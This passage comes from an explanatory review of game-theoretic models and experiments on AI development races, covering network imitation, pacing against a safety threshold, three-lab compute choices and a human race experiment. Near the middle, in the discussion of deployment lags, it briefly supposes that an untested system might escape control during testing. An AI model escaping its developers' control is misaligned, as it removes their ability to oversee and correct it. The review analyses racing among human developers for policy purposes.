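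A single, final prize is a bigger problem for the argument. If developers are racing for artificial general intelligence, a company with 20 rivals can still win only once. Having many rivals doesn't increase its winnings, and it makes it more likely that somebody else gets there first. The network model suits an industry with many separate contests, such as one for legal software and another for medical imaging, better than it suits the race for artificial general intelligence, which worries people most.

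### Fixing the hubs as safe

If developers copy hubs, a regulator might need to control only the hubs. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this by making some developers permanently safe regardless of their payoffs, starting with the developer that had the most links and working down. In the short race, they compared a risk of 0.5, where developers gain more if everyone works safely, with a risk of 0.1, where they gain more from unsafe work.

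At the higher risk, safe work increased sharply as the hubs were made permanently safe. Making developers with a middling number of links safe too helped less, and the gains soon levelled off. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made the same top tenth of developers permanently safe but started with the least connected of them, the sharp early rise disappeared. At the lower risk, making the hubs safe reduced useful unsafe work only gradually, because most other developers went on as before. The researchers recommend making the hubs safe when a regulator doesn't know the risk, since this does much good if the risk is high and limited harm if it is low.

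Even in the model, fixing only a random tenth of the hubs as safe had little effect. Giving those hubs extra speed didn't help much, and neither did giving them so much money (10 million per round) that any neighbour comparing itself with them was certain to copy them. This is probably because the neighbours don't receive the subsidy. A small developer that copies a rich safe hub still gets 1.8 from each race against an unsafe rival, and it switches back the next time it compares itself with that rival.

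A permanently safe hub also needs other safe developers around it before its neighbours would want to copy it. If every other developer is unsafe, a safe hub with 20 links earns 36, while a neighbour with four links earns about 190 at a risk of 0.5. The hub would need at least four safe neighbours to earn more than such a neighbour. A regulator that began with an unsafe industry might therefore have to get a hub and several of its rivals to act safely at the same time.

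The effect was larger in the long race, where making only the largest hub permanently safe, one developer in 1,000, turned the whole population safe in most runs. With a detection probability of 0.6, a developer earns more by being safe, whichever rival it faces, so only the influence of the hubs was sustaining unsafe work. A safe hub among unsafe neighbours earns 40.8, about nine times as much as a neighbour with four links. An ordinary hub might later switch to unsafe work as its neighbours became safe and its income fell, but a permanently safe hub can't.

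At a risk of 0.3, this is what developers as a group would want. At a risk of 0.1, it lowers their income by about 13 percent, because two safe developers get 1.005 each and two unsafe ones 1.159. The policy therefore works well when the risk in a short race is uncertain, but poorly when the length of the race is uncertain. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that conditionally safe developers might prevent the loss, but they did not simulate any. As in the basic model, the loss falls only on the developers.

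These effects all require hubs, since making a tenth of the developers permanently safe in a complete graph had almost no effect on the rest. At a risk of 0.5 the race is a prisoner's dilemma, so a fixed safe minority only gives unsafe developers slower rivals. Cimpeanu and colleagues think the minority would matter more if developers were less sensitive to differences in income. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* notes a similar condition in models of mixed human and AI populations, where a small share of agents that always cooperate can keep cooperation going, but how much they help depends on how strongly the others respond to success.

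### The handful at the frontier

Cimpeanu and colleagues argue that these results apply to AI because real industries have hubs, citing research on alliances between firms and on scientists who write papers together. But those networks show collaboration, while the links in the model represent rivalry, and a company with many partners doesn't necessarily have many competitors.

A handful of frontier AI companies sell similar general-purpose models, and nearly all compete with each other. Five companies that all compete form a complete graph, in which each has four rivals and none is a hub. The well-mixed model fits them better, and in that model the dilemma zone does not shrink. *How costly punishment, diversity, and density of connectivity influence cooperation*, a simulation of the prisoner's dilemma, likewise found that diversity in the network helped cooperation only when connections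 also became sparser.

The frontier companies are plausibly the hubs of a larger network that includes thousands of smaller developers, but the mechanism depends on the small firms reacting before the other hubs do. Suppose five frontier labs each have 20 rivals, namely the other four labs and 16 smaller firms, and everyone is safe. If one lab starts to skip precautions, its income rises from 1,020 to 1,210, and the income of each other lab falls to about 971. In the model, the small firms would probably copy the careless lab first and remove its advantage before another lab followed. But real frontier labs watch each other closely and can respond within months. If the other four copy the careless lab before the small firms do, each of the five earns about 1,090 for a while, more than a lab that stayed safe. Then the small firms copy them, and each of the five ends up with 612.

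The model also uses the same links for rivalry and imitation, but a small medical company might adopt the testing practices of a famous lab it doesn't compete with. In the model, an unsafe hub's income falls from 1,210 to 612 only because the firms that copy it are also its rivals. If its imitators were in other markets, its income would stay high and they would keep copying it.

The network version also keeps the assumption that all developers have equal resources. A hub earns far more than its rivals but develops no faster than they do. In practice it would spend some of the money on chips and staff. A safe hub might use them to stay ahead without skipping safety precautions, while an unsafe one might use its early profits to build a lead before its neighbours caught up. The more common outcome would depend on which kind of hub got rich first, and the unsafe hub starts with the higher income.

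### Players who respond to their neighbours

Developers in the network model are either always safe or always unsafe. Cimpeanu and colleagues left out conditional strategies to keep the problem manageable. They expect these strategies to matter little in short races and more in long ones, as in the basic model, but they state this expectation only for networks in which every developer has the same number of links.

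Research on the prisoner's dilemma suggests this gap may matter. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro (2012) replaced simple imitators with players who behave as people did in experiments. Some always cooperate, some never do, and many are "moody conditional cooperators", whose next move depends on their neighbours' moves and their own last move. With this mixture, cooperation reached the same level on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that people in an AI race game also react strongly to their rival's previous move, so the effect of hubs could disappear there for the same reason.

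*Data-driven evolutionary game models for the spread of fairness and cooperation* notes that earlier laboratory experiments failed to confirm the benefit of unequal networks. *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, by Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), is a partial exception (this is not the Han who built the race models). It uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing.

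In groups of 48, half the players made offers and half responded. After 30 rounds with changing partners, the experimenters identified the six responders in each group who had insisted on the largest shares. They then placed everyone on a fixed network. In one version, all players had four partners. In two others, six responders had seven partners each and the other responders had three. Offers were most generous, averaging 47.9 out of 100, when the six demanding responders had seven partners each. They were lower when those six had three partners each, and lowest when everyone had four.

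This looks like a human version of fixing the hubs as safe, and it supports the idea that who occupies the hubs matters more than whether there are hubs. But the demanding players could punish low offers by rejecting them, and the players who made offers learned that generous offers earned them more. A safe developer in the AI race has no such power over an unsafe one. It can only set an example, which in a short race gives rivals little reason to follow until enough of them already have. The experiment is closer to a world in which a large customer or a cloud provider refuses to deal with careless developers.

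### Networks since 2022

No later study seems to have put the AI race itself on a network. Han, who co-wrote the 2022 study, listed the combined effect of hubs and of incentives or safety commitments as an open question that year. Much of the modelling since then has addressed other parts of the problem. *Trust AI Regulation? (2024)* models populations of users, AI creators and regulators to examine when creators have a reason to build safe systems and users have a reason to trust them. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation? (2025)* has language models play these three roles. It treats each group as an average, with no market niches or particular rivals, and lists networks and competition between developers as future work. Races between language models, such as those in *Humans Are More Diverse (2026)*, have used groups of two to five.

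Models of other games have relaxed the assumption that links between players never change. *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks (2026)*, a review of networks with several layers, reports that when players can drop old partners and choose new ones, cooperation often spreads where defection would otherwise win. It also describes a prisoner's dilemma on two separate networks, in which players who often beat their opponents can form a link to the other network and earn extra from it. About half the players end up with such links, most of them cooperators, and cooperation survives in conditions where it would die out on either network alone.

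Like the 2022 study, these findings show that unequal connections can protect cooperation. The two-network model has a similar mechanism, in which some players earn more through extra links. The findings are harder to apply to a race, though. Cooperators benefit from choosing their partners because they can stop dealing with cheats. A lab can't end its rivalry with a careless competitor by refusing to take part, since the competitor will go on selling to the same customers. Adaptive links would better model suppliers, investors and customers, who can stop dealing with a lab.

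### More diversity or more inequality

Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that policymakers could increase "heterogeneity or diversity in the network" to ease the tensions of a race. They mention letting an outside authority alter the links between developers, or changing who can see what information, but leave the details to further research. In the short conference version, they also refer to strong diversity among participants.

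In the simulations, diversity means that a few developers, the hubs, have many more rivals than the rest and earn many times as much. It does not mean a mixture of companies with different products and ideas, since all developers have the same two strategies, costs and technology. A policy could increase this kind of diversity by helping the largest companies enter more markets. A more egalitarian version would not work, because the normalised results show that the benefit disappears when hubs are no richer than other developers.

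More inequality may not always be better. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, studied networks between the two extremes that most researchers compare. In a prisoner's dilemma on large networks, cooperation needed some inequality in the number of links but did best at an intermediate level. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, found that unequal connections can hinder cooperation. In some conditions, tight clusters of cooperators who shield one another from defectors sustain cooperation better than the best-connected players do. This finding fits the stronger results for DMS networks and suggests that groups of rivals who all compete with one another may deserve as much attention as the largest companies.

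Concentration also has risks that the model leaves out. A hub that most of the industry copies can spread a mistake as easily as a good practice, and a regulator that relies on a few dominant companies may find them hard to overrule. Building up hubs would mean accepting some of the concentration of power that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of. In return, it would improve safety only if the hubs were careful and their rivals copied them, with the smaller companies doing so before the other hubs.

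## Models in which firms plan ahead and share the risk of catastrophe

In most of the models so far, developers copy whoever earns more, and careful developers usually survive a rival's disaster. Economists have also built models in which firms work out what their rivals will do and one disaster ends everybody's profits. A firm in these models has new reasons to hold back, because speeding up may lead its rival to do the same, and coming second doesn't protect it from the winner's mistakes.

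These reasons are not always enough. Two models from autumn 2026 reach quite different results, largely because firms in one can react to each other at any moment, while labs in the other choose their speed only once.

### A race against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September 2026, models two equal firms. At any moment, each can choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and a year at full speed adds one unit to its capability. Safety research and institutions determine the safety threshold, which is the level of capability that the world can handle safely at a given time. They advance at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, that the firms don't control.

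While the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold, no disaster can happen. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The yearly rate at which this happens, called the hazard, rises or stays the same as that firm moves further above the threshold. If the firm pauses, the danger remains until safety catches up, because the system that is too capable still exists.

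Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at a smaller rate β. Suppose α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5. (These numbers are only an illustration.) If both firms race, each one's profits grow by 10 percent a year, the difference between α and β. If both pace, which means moving along the threshold at the speed of safety, profits grow by 5 percent and there is no danger. Racing therefore brings an extra 5 percent of growth a year in exchange for the hazard. If the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold, both firms do better by pacing when

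λ > (1 − g)(α − β),

which here is 5 percent a year.

The table gives the value of each firm in multiples of its current annual profit, when the two start level on the threshold and discount future profits at 12 percent a year. (The model needs a discount rate above α − β, here 10 percent, because otherwise endless growth without a disaster would be worth an infinite amount.)

| Hazard per year | Both race | Both pace | What can last |
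|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20.0 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 10% | 8.3 | 14.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 4.5 | 14.3 | Only pacing |

As in the basic model, the payoffs include only the firms' own earnings. If the risk of disaster is 4 percent a year, both firms would rather race, even though the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about one in three.

### Preferring restraint is not enough

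Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's strategy depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold, and neither firm would want to deviate from any starting point. When the hazard is below 5 percent, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. Between 5 and 15 percent, both are equilibria, so at 10 percent the firms may race even though both would be better off pacing. Above 15 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium, but unconditional racing is not.

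The upper boundary is (1 − g)α. To see where it comes from, take a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will always race. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, it removes the hazard until the rival catches up, but it gives up 15 percent a year in growth from its own capability. It therefore slows down only if the hazard is above 15 percent. (A firm exactly level with such a rival can't reduce the risk at all by slowing, because the rival then sets the frontier.)

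Between the two boundaries, the firms again face a coordination game, because the value of slowing down depends on what the leader expects to happen afterwards. Suppose the leader is at the threshold, half a unit ahead of its rival, and the hazard above the threshold is 10 percent. If it races from the start, it is worth 8.3 times its current profit. If it slows to the speed of safety, its rival draws level after a year. Slowing down makes the leader worth 13.0 times its current profit if both firms pace from then on, but only 8.0 times if both race.

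The threat of permanent racing can also keep both firms pacing. Both pace as long as neither breaks the agreement, and both race forever once one does. The threat is believable if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. In that case, it sustains pacing if and only if each firm's payoff from pacing is at least as high as its payoff from racing.

But firms that cooperate won't necessarily choose safety, because the interest they share is in profits. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the discount rate plus the hazard is less than α, both firms can do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The example meets this condition at a hazard of 10 percent, since adding the discount rate of 12 percent gives 22 percent, which is less than the α of 30 percent.

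The finding that low risk leads to racing is weaker when firms can use any strategy, including ones based on the whole history of play. The proof that level firms always race in this case requires heavy discounting. With the example's numbers, the discount rate and the hazard must add up to more than 130 percent a year. At ordinary discount rates, lasting joint pacing is still impossible when the hazard is below 5 percent, but the proof doesn't rule out other patterns of partial restraint.

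Faster safety research helps in every version of the model, because firms give up less by pacing. If safety advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two boundaries would fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent.

### Leaders who wait and followers who chase

Under the pacing strategy, when one firm is ahead, the follower always races until it catches up. This does no harm in the model, where only the most advanced system can cause a disaster. It also shortens the leader's wait, which makes the leader more willing to wait.

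With a constant hazard, the leader either starts waiting for its rival at once or never waits. In the example, a leader at the threshold that faces a 10 percent hazard waits for a rival up to about 3.6 units behind, and races forever if its lead is larger. Closing a 3.6-unit gap takes about seven years, during which the leader's profits shrink by 5 percent a year. At a hazard of 6 percent, the leader waits only for a rival within 0.7 units. Above 15 percent, it waits however far behind the rival is. If the hazard rises gradually with distance from the threshold, the leader may keep racing for a while before it pauses.

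Timing also matters when the firms are level. If they race from the threshold for 4.3 years, again with a 10 percent yearly hazard, they end up about 2.1 units above it, and a pause would have to last another 4.3 years for safety to catch up. During the pause the hazard would continue and profits would not grow. Beyond this point both firms would rather keep racing, although both would have gained from pacing at the start. An agreement that comes too late may therefore no longer be worth keeping, even if the yearly hazard has not changed.

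### What rivals can't see

A lab often has a better model in-house than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag, a fixed time that must pass before a new model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival. A firm that has promised to pace can race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival responds, the rival can no longer catch up.

A longer lag makes this more tempting. In the example, pacing can survive a lag of up to 1.4 years when the hazard is 6 percent, and up to 7.7 years when it is 10 percent. A six-month lag raises the hazard at which pacing becomes possible only from 5 to about 5.4 percent, so a few months of secrecy prevent cooperation only where it was barely worthwhile. Secrecy could be more harmful with other numbers. The model also assumes that an undeployed system can't cause a disaster, which is doubtful if the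 system might escape control during testing.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, which assesses the risks of AI systems, could work inside labs and track progress before deployment. This seems to contradict the older model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which two teams took more risks when they knew each other's capabilities, but those teams chose only once. Firms that can respond to what they observe also have something to lose if rivals see them racing.

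In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use an earlier model to study the speed of that answer. Here a firm that stops developing can never start again, and the danger ends once both have stopped. With the profits from the example and a hazard that rises with capability, the firms would do best to stop together when the hazard reaches 10 percent a year, but they continue until it reaches 30 percent. If one firm stopped before then, its rival would keep going because it would still gain 30 percent from each further unit, and the firm that had stopped couldn't punish it by resuming. At 30 percent each firm can safely stop, because it knows that the other will see this and stop too.

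If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, even that limit can disappear, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh find that every equilibrium ends in disaster when each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be a type that never stops. With a middling level of trust, immediate stopping and racing to disaster are both possible, and faster detection can at first make things worse. Each firm then loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so it would rather stop second. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

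### Three labs choose their speed

Gan's model, from November 2026, quantifies the difference between the speed labs choose and the speed they would agree on. Three equal labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share throughout the period. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

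Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs the period in which dangerous systems are present. In Gan's main scenario, going slower is safer. Whether a lab slows down depends on how large a reduction in hazard it requires before accepting another month of delay.

For one of the three labs, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75 percent of what it has at stake. Getting the money sooner accounts for 0.25 points of this, and better odds of winning the commercial prize account for the other 2.5. Since the lab counts only its own third of the loss that its speed threatens, it slows down only if a month of delay reduces the hazard by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. If a common rule sets the same research share for everyone, no lab gains on another and the labs count the whole loss, so a reduction of 0.25 points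 is enough to make the delay worthwhile.

In the table, "whole loss counted" means that each lab takes into account all the hazard its research adds but still competes for the prize.

| | Share of compute for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Whole loss counted | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
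| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The figures in the racing row are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments about a scenario, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to use half their computing power for research. With that setting, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. So the model shows how much a common rule might achieve if the scenario were right, but not that competition creates a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

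The 69-month estimate depends just as heavily on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months. Cutting the research share by a factor of about 800 makes the takeoff period less than four times as long, because by the end the labs have nearly 3,000 times as much computing power as at the start. If computing power grew more slowly, the same cut would delay progress for much longer.

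### Which force does the damage

To separate the danger that comes from the contest from the danger that comes from the loss labs don't count, Gan removes one at a time. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, and making labs count the whole loss then lowers it to 6 percent. In this order, the contest accounts for 91 percent of the difference between racing and a common rule. In the opposite order, making labs count the whole loss lowers the probability from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, so the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the difference.

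The order in which the two forces are removed matters because they multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the loss behaves as if every advantage of speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large, so removing either force also weakens the other. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the joint effect, but this split is a convention that nobody could check by observing labs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the prize's average share falls to 44 percent and the uncounted loss accounts for the larger part.

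Adding labs strengthens both forces. Two racing labs would devote 11 percent of their computing power to research and face a 53 percent risk of catastrophe. Four would devote 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 percent risk. These figures assume that each lab contributes less to the danger as the number of labs grows. If each lab's contribution does not shrink, labs race hardest when there are three, and each may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs.

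This second version is closer to the contest Polborn studied, where the gain from a small step ahead is proportional to (N − 1)/N² with N players. This factor falls from 1/4 with two players to 2/9 with three and 3/16 with four, while the loss of one's own life or business doesn't shrink as more players join.

### Restraint by one lab, open research and audits

If one of Gan's three labs on its own adopts the slow speed that the common rule would require, its rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from the lab's own slowdown. Even if the rivals didn't react, the probability would fall to 61 percent, because one of three dangerous projects would have almost stopped.

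Whether rivals slow down when one lab shows a little restraint depends on the size of the prize. In the main scenario they barely react, and with a smaller prize they would speed up. So in this model, a lab that hopes to lead by example can't be sure that rivals will follow.

Fully open research has a much larger effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, each lab's work would advance all of them equally, and none could get ahead. Labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. In practice, publication comes with delays, and labs would have a reason to keep their best ideas private. Open findings would also reach foreign rivals and people who want to misuse them, and Gan includes neither group. Showing outsiders how capable a model is, as embedded evaluators would, is a much smaller step than publishing how to build it.

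Audits that improve safety work without limiting speed, as under the White House Accord of September 2026, reduce the risk of catastrophe less than a common rule does. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 percent, because racing labs put the remaining 75 percent into capability research. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the probability is 4.1 percent. The model probably exaggerates how much labs would put into capability research, since their payoff doesn't include income from customers and they therefore leave no computing power to serve them.

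If safety research became 25 percent more productive and labs kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But labs speed up in response, so it falls only to 66 percent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a stronger form of this effect in races between states. A modest improvement in the safety of the most powerful version of a technology can lead states to deploy it instead of a weaker version they understood better, and total risk can then rise.

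### Where the numbers stop working

Gan reports several cases in which the calibration fails. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs choose a 50 percent research share. At nine months, a lab whose rivals chose that share would do better by either almost stopping or going as fast as it could. Takeoff periods this short are plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months.

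The calibration also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because impatience and the uncounted loss then push labs past the 50 percent share even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a probability of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't limited to a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the full-speed probability used in the model, but applying them directly would put the model outside the range where the split between the two forces is meaningful.

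The results also depend on safety research being productive enough. If extra time produced no safety knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, so racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require it. With half the assumed productivity, Gan found no equilibrium in which the three labs behave alike. The main results keep the same direction under many other changes, such as a 36-month takeoff, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

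### When equal firms can hold back

Fudenberg and Koh's three ranges of hazard resemble the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones of Han and colleagues. In both models, firms race at low risk and prefer that outcome, and they hold back at high risk. The models differ in the middle range, where firms that imitate each other come to work carelessly, while firms that plan ahead may settle on either racing or holding back. A regulator who believed the imitation model would impose a rule in that range, while one who believed Fudenberg and Koh might first try to give the firms a way to check on each other.

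Gan's labs are just as rational and fear the same catastrophe, yet they race because they can't respond to one another after the start. Foresight alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. The kind of prize also matters. In the short race of Han and colleagues, retaliation came too late to have an effect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has no finish line. A small lead brings slightly higher profits, and a rival that notices soon enough can stop the lead from growing. The model is therefore a better guide to competition for customers than to a race for one decisive breakthrough.

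Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race of the decisive kind and argues that even an enormous catastrophe won't deter either player from deploying first. Two equal players each decide whether to do so. If the leader's system fails, both suffer the same loss, D, with the same probability. D therefore cancels out when a player compares leading with following, which leaves only the prize and the cost of deploying.

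The algebra is right, but it assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys at once and creates the same danger. If the other instead deploys only half the time, waiting avoids half of the expected loss, and a larger catastrophe makes deployment less attractive. So Tan's disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is more about whether firms expect a rival to match their restraint than about how much they fear disaster.

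Fear of catastrophe can speed up a race. Tan adds a player who believes that its own safety work is better than its rival's. If it thinks its system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance, deploying first appears to reduce the expected loss by a tenth of D. The worse the possible catastrophe, the stronger its reason to hurry. If two labs each believe this about the other, both will race, even though at least one of them is wrong.

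### When a clear leader helps or hurts

A race between equal firms may not be the most dangerous kind. In the basic model, a developer can take every precaution if it is so far ahead that no careless rival could overtake it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that a large lead may be less safe than this implies, because at middle levels of hazard a leader gives up a small lead to pace development jointly with its rivals but may keep racing to protect a large one.

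*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two countries that each either race or pause, and puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent. When the countries are nearly level, both race unless they regard a catastrophe as very bad, since racing could easily decide the winner. With a larger gap, the leader is more willing to pause because it expects to win anyway. The laggard may then race to overtake it, and will pause only if it also fears catastrophe enough.

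Stafford and colleagues find that the laggard's choice depends on its capability and on how hostile the two sides are. A laggard that can accept its rival's victory, or that has little chance of winning, doesn't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up, so a clear lead makes the race safer. If the two sides are bitter enemies and the laggard is not far behind, it will gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can compete without taking such large risks.

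These models differ most on who can cause the disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced system is dangerous, so a follower can race safely while the leader waits. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard knows less about its technology and can ruin both sides by deploying it hastily. If a less advanced system can cause a catastrophe, the leader's waiting helps only if the laggard waits too. Stafford and colleagues note that outsiders could make such a race safer by helping either the laggard catch up or the leader pull further ahead. They think it may be better to reduce hostility between the two, since in their model less hostility never increases the risk of disaster.

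## Experiments with people and language models playing the race

The models above make different assumptions about how a developer responds to a rival. Laboratory experiments can show what people do in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Fernández Domingos and Han released in July 2026, seems to be the only experiment in which people in a race also make a choice about safety.

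### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them at random. Each person played a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe move advanced a player 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. Between rounds, players could see both companies' last moves, positions, earnings and accumulated risks. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds.

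The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. An unsafe move also earned 1.4 points more than a safe one in the same round, whatever the rival did. At the end, the winner, but not the loser, risked losing everything earned in the race. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a winner who had played unsafe in every round, and half that for one who had done so in half the rounds.

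Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards.

### No difference between 60 and 90 percent

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They had expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and a person's general taste for risk to predict unsafe play.

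| Maximum risk | Unsafe moves | Risk to a winner with that share of unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 6% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 51% |

The two higher-risk groups behaved almost identically, although a typical winner's chance of losing everything rose from a third to a half.

To measure taste for risk, the researchers had each person choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice did not predict how people played. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a correlation of −0.015 between the choice of gamble and unsafe play.

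People played unsafe about 8 percentage points more often at 10 percent than at the higher levels, and the difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But the researchers added the 10 percent group later, after the first results surprised them, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and for the influence of paired players on each other.

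### What players responded to

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns by estimating how the odds of an unsafe move depended on what had happened earlier in the race. The table gives the coefficients from their fullest model. The third column shows how each would change a player's chance of playing unsafe if that chance were otherwise 50 percent.

| What had happened | Coefficient | Chance of an unsafe move | p-value |
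|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's last move was unsafe | +0.607 | 65% | 0.002 |
| The player was one step further ahead | −0.296 | 43% | 0.048 |
| The player's first move was unsafe | +0.217 | 55% | Between 0.05 and 0.1 |
| The player's own last move was unsafe | −0.193 | 45% | Above 0.1 |

(The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were really none. Researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.)

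The rival's last move has the clearest effect, and it is significant in every version of this analysis that includes it. Pham and colleagues found the same when they trained an algorithm to predict each person's next move from five facts about the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight, and the gap between the players for only 14 percent. But the algorithm did only slightly better than guessing.

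Even this effect depends on the statistical method. In the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.28 (p = 0.057). That analysis may understate how much players copied each other. Since the pairs were random, a pair may have played unsafe throughout because one player influenced the other, and the baseline would absorb part of that influence.

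The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players have just played safe. Other terms in the model change it to +0.170 when the player had just played unsafe and the rival safe, and to +0.205 when both players had played unsafe. In both cases, players who were further ahead were more likely to play unsafe again. Because well over half of all moves were unsafe, rounds in which both players had just played safe must have been a minority. A simpler model with one coefficient for all situations gives +0.106, which is not significant and has the opposite sign to the one the theory predicts.

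Unsafe moves put players ahead, so someone who likes to play unsafe will often be leading and will often play unsafe again. This can hide any tendency of leaders to relax. To separate the effect of leading from a player's taste for unsafe play, an experimenter would have to give some players a head start at random. Pham and colleagues sorted the participants into four types and placed only 5.6 percent in a "catch-up" type, though the boundaries between the types were blurred.

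Earlier experiments also support the idea that people take risks because they fear falling behind. In tournament experiments cited by Fernández Domingos and Han, people took more risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner received a larger share of the prize.

### A model with a great deal of noise

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which 100 imitators choose among four strategies. Three come from the basic model. The fourth opens with an unsafe move and then copies the rival, and they added it because many participants had played roughly that way.

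If imitators respond strongly to differences in earnings (β = 2), the always-unsafe strategy dominates when the maximum risk is below 20 percent, the strategy that opens unsafe and then copies dominates between 20 and 60 percent, and conditional safety dominates above 60 percent. The share of unsafe moves should therefore fall sharply somewhere between 60 and 90 percent. According to Pham and colleagues, the model predicts 99.2 percent unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98.0 percent at 60 percent, and 1.9 percent at 90 percent. The participants' shares were 64, 56 and 56 percent, far from the predictions at all three risk levels.

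The model approximates the participants' behavior only with a great deal of noise. In the best fit, imitators choose a strategy at random 5 percent of the time and β is 0.01, so an imitator copies a rival who earns 10 points more with a probability of only 52.5 percent. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 6.8 each. Even that gap raises the probability of copying to only 63 percent.

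If earnings had no influence, the four strategies would be equally common on average and half of all moves would be unsafe. The participants' share of unsafe moves was not far above half, so a model that adds a slight lean towards unsafe play to pure chance was bound to fit fairly well. The fit is therefore weak evidence that people use these four strategies.

### What this means for the theory

The basic model predicts that developers become careful once their own risk is high enough, but the participants did not, even when careless play was ruinous for the pair. This counts against relying on private risk alone to slow racers down, for instance by making accidents more costly to the company that has them.

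The experiment is only an indirect test of the evolutionary theory, which predicts where a population ends up after its members have repeatedly compared earnings and copied one another. Each participant played a single race and never saw how other pairs had done. People who had watched several careless winners lose everything might have responded to the difference between 60 and 90 percent.

The results fit models with conditional strategies better. People tended to match their rival's last move, so safe play, like unsafe play, could sustain itself once it began. But the players could see each other's last moves immediately. A lab that learns of its rival's shortcuts a year late, or from a rumour, can't respond in the same way.

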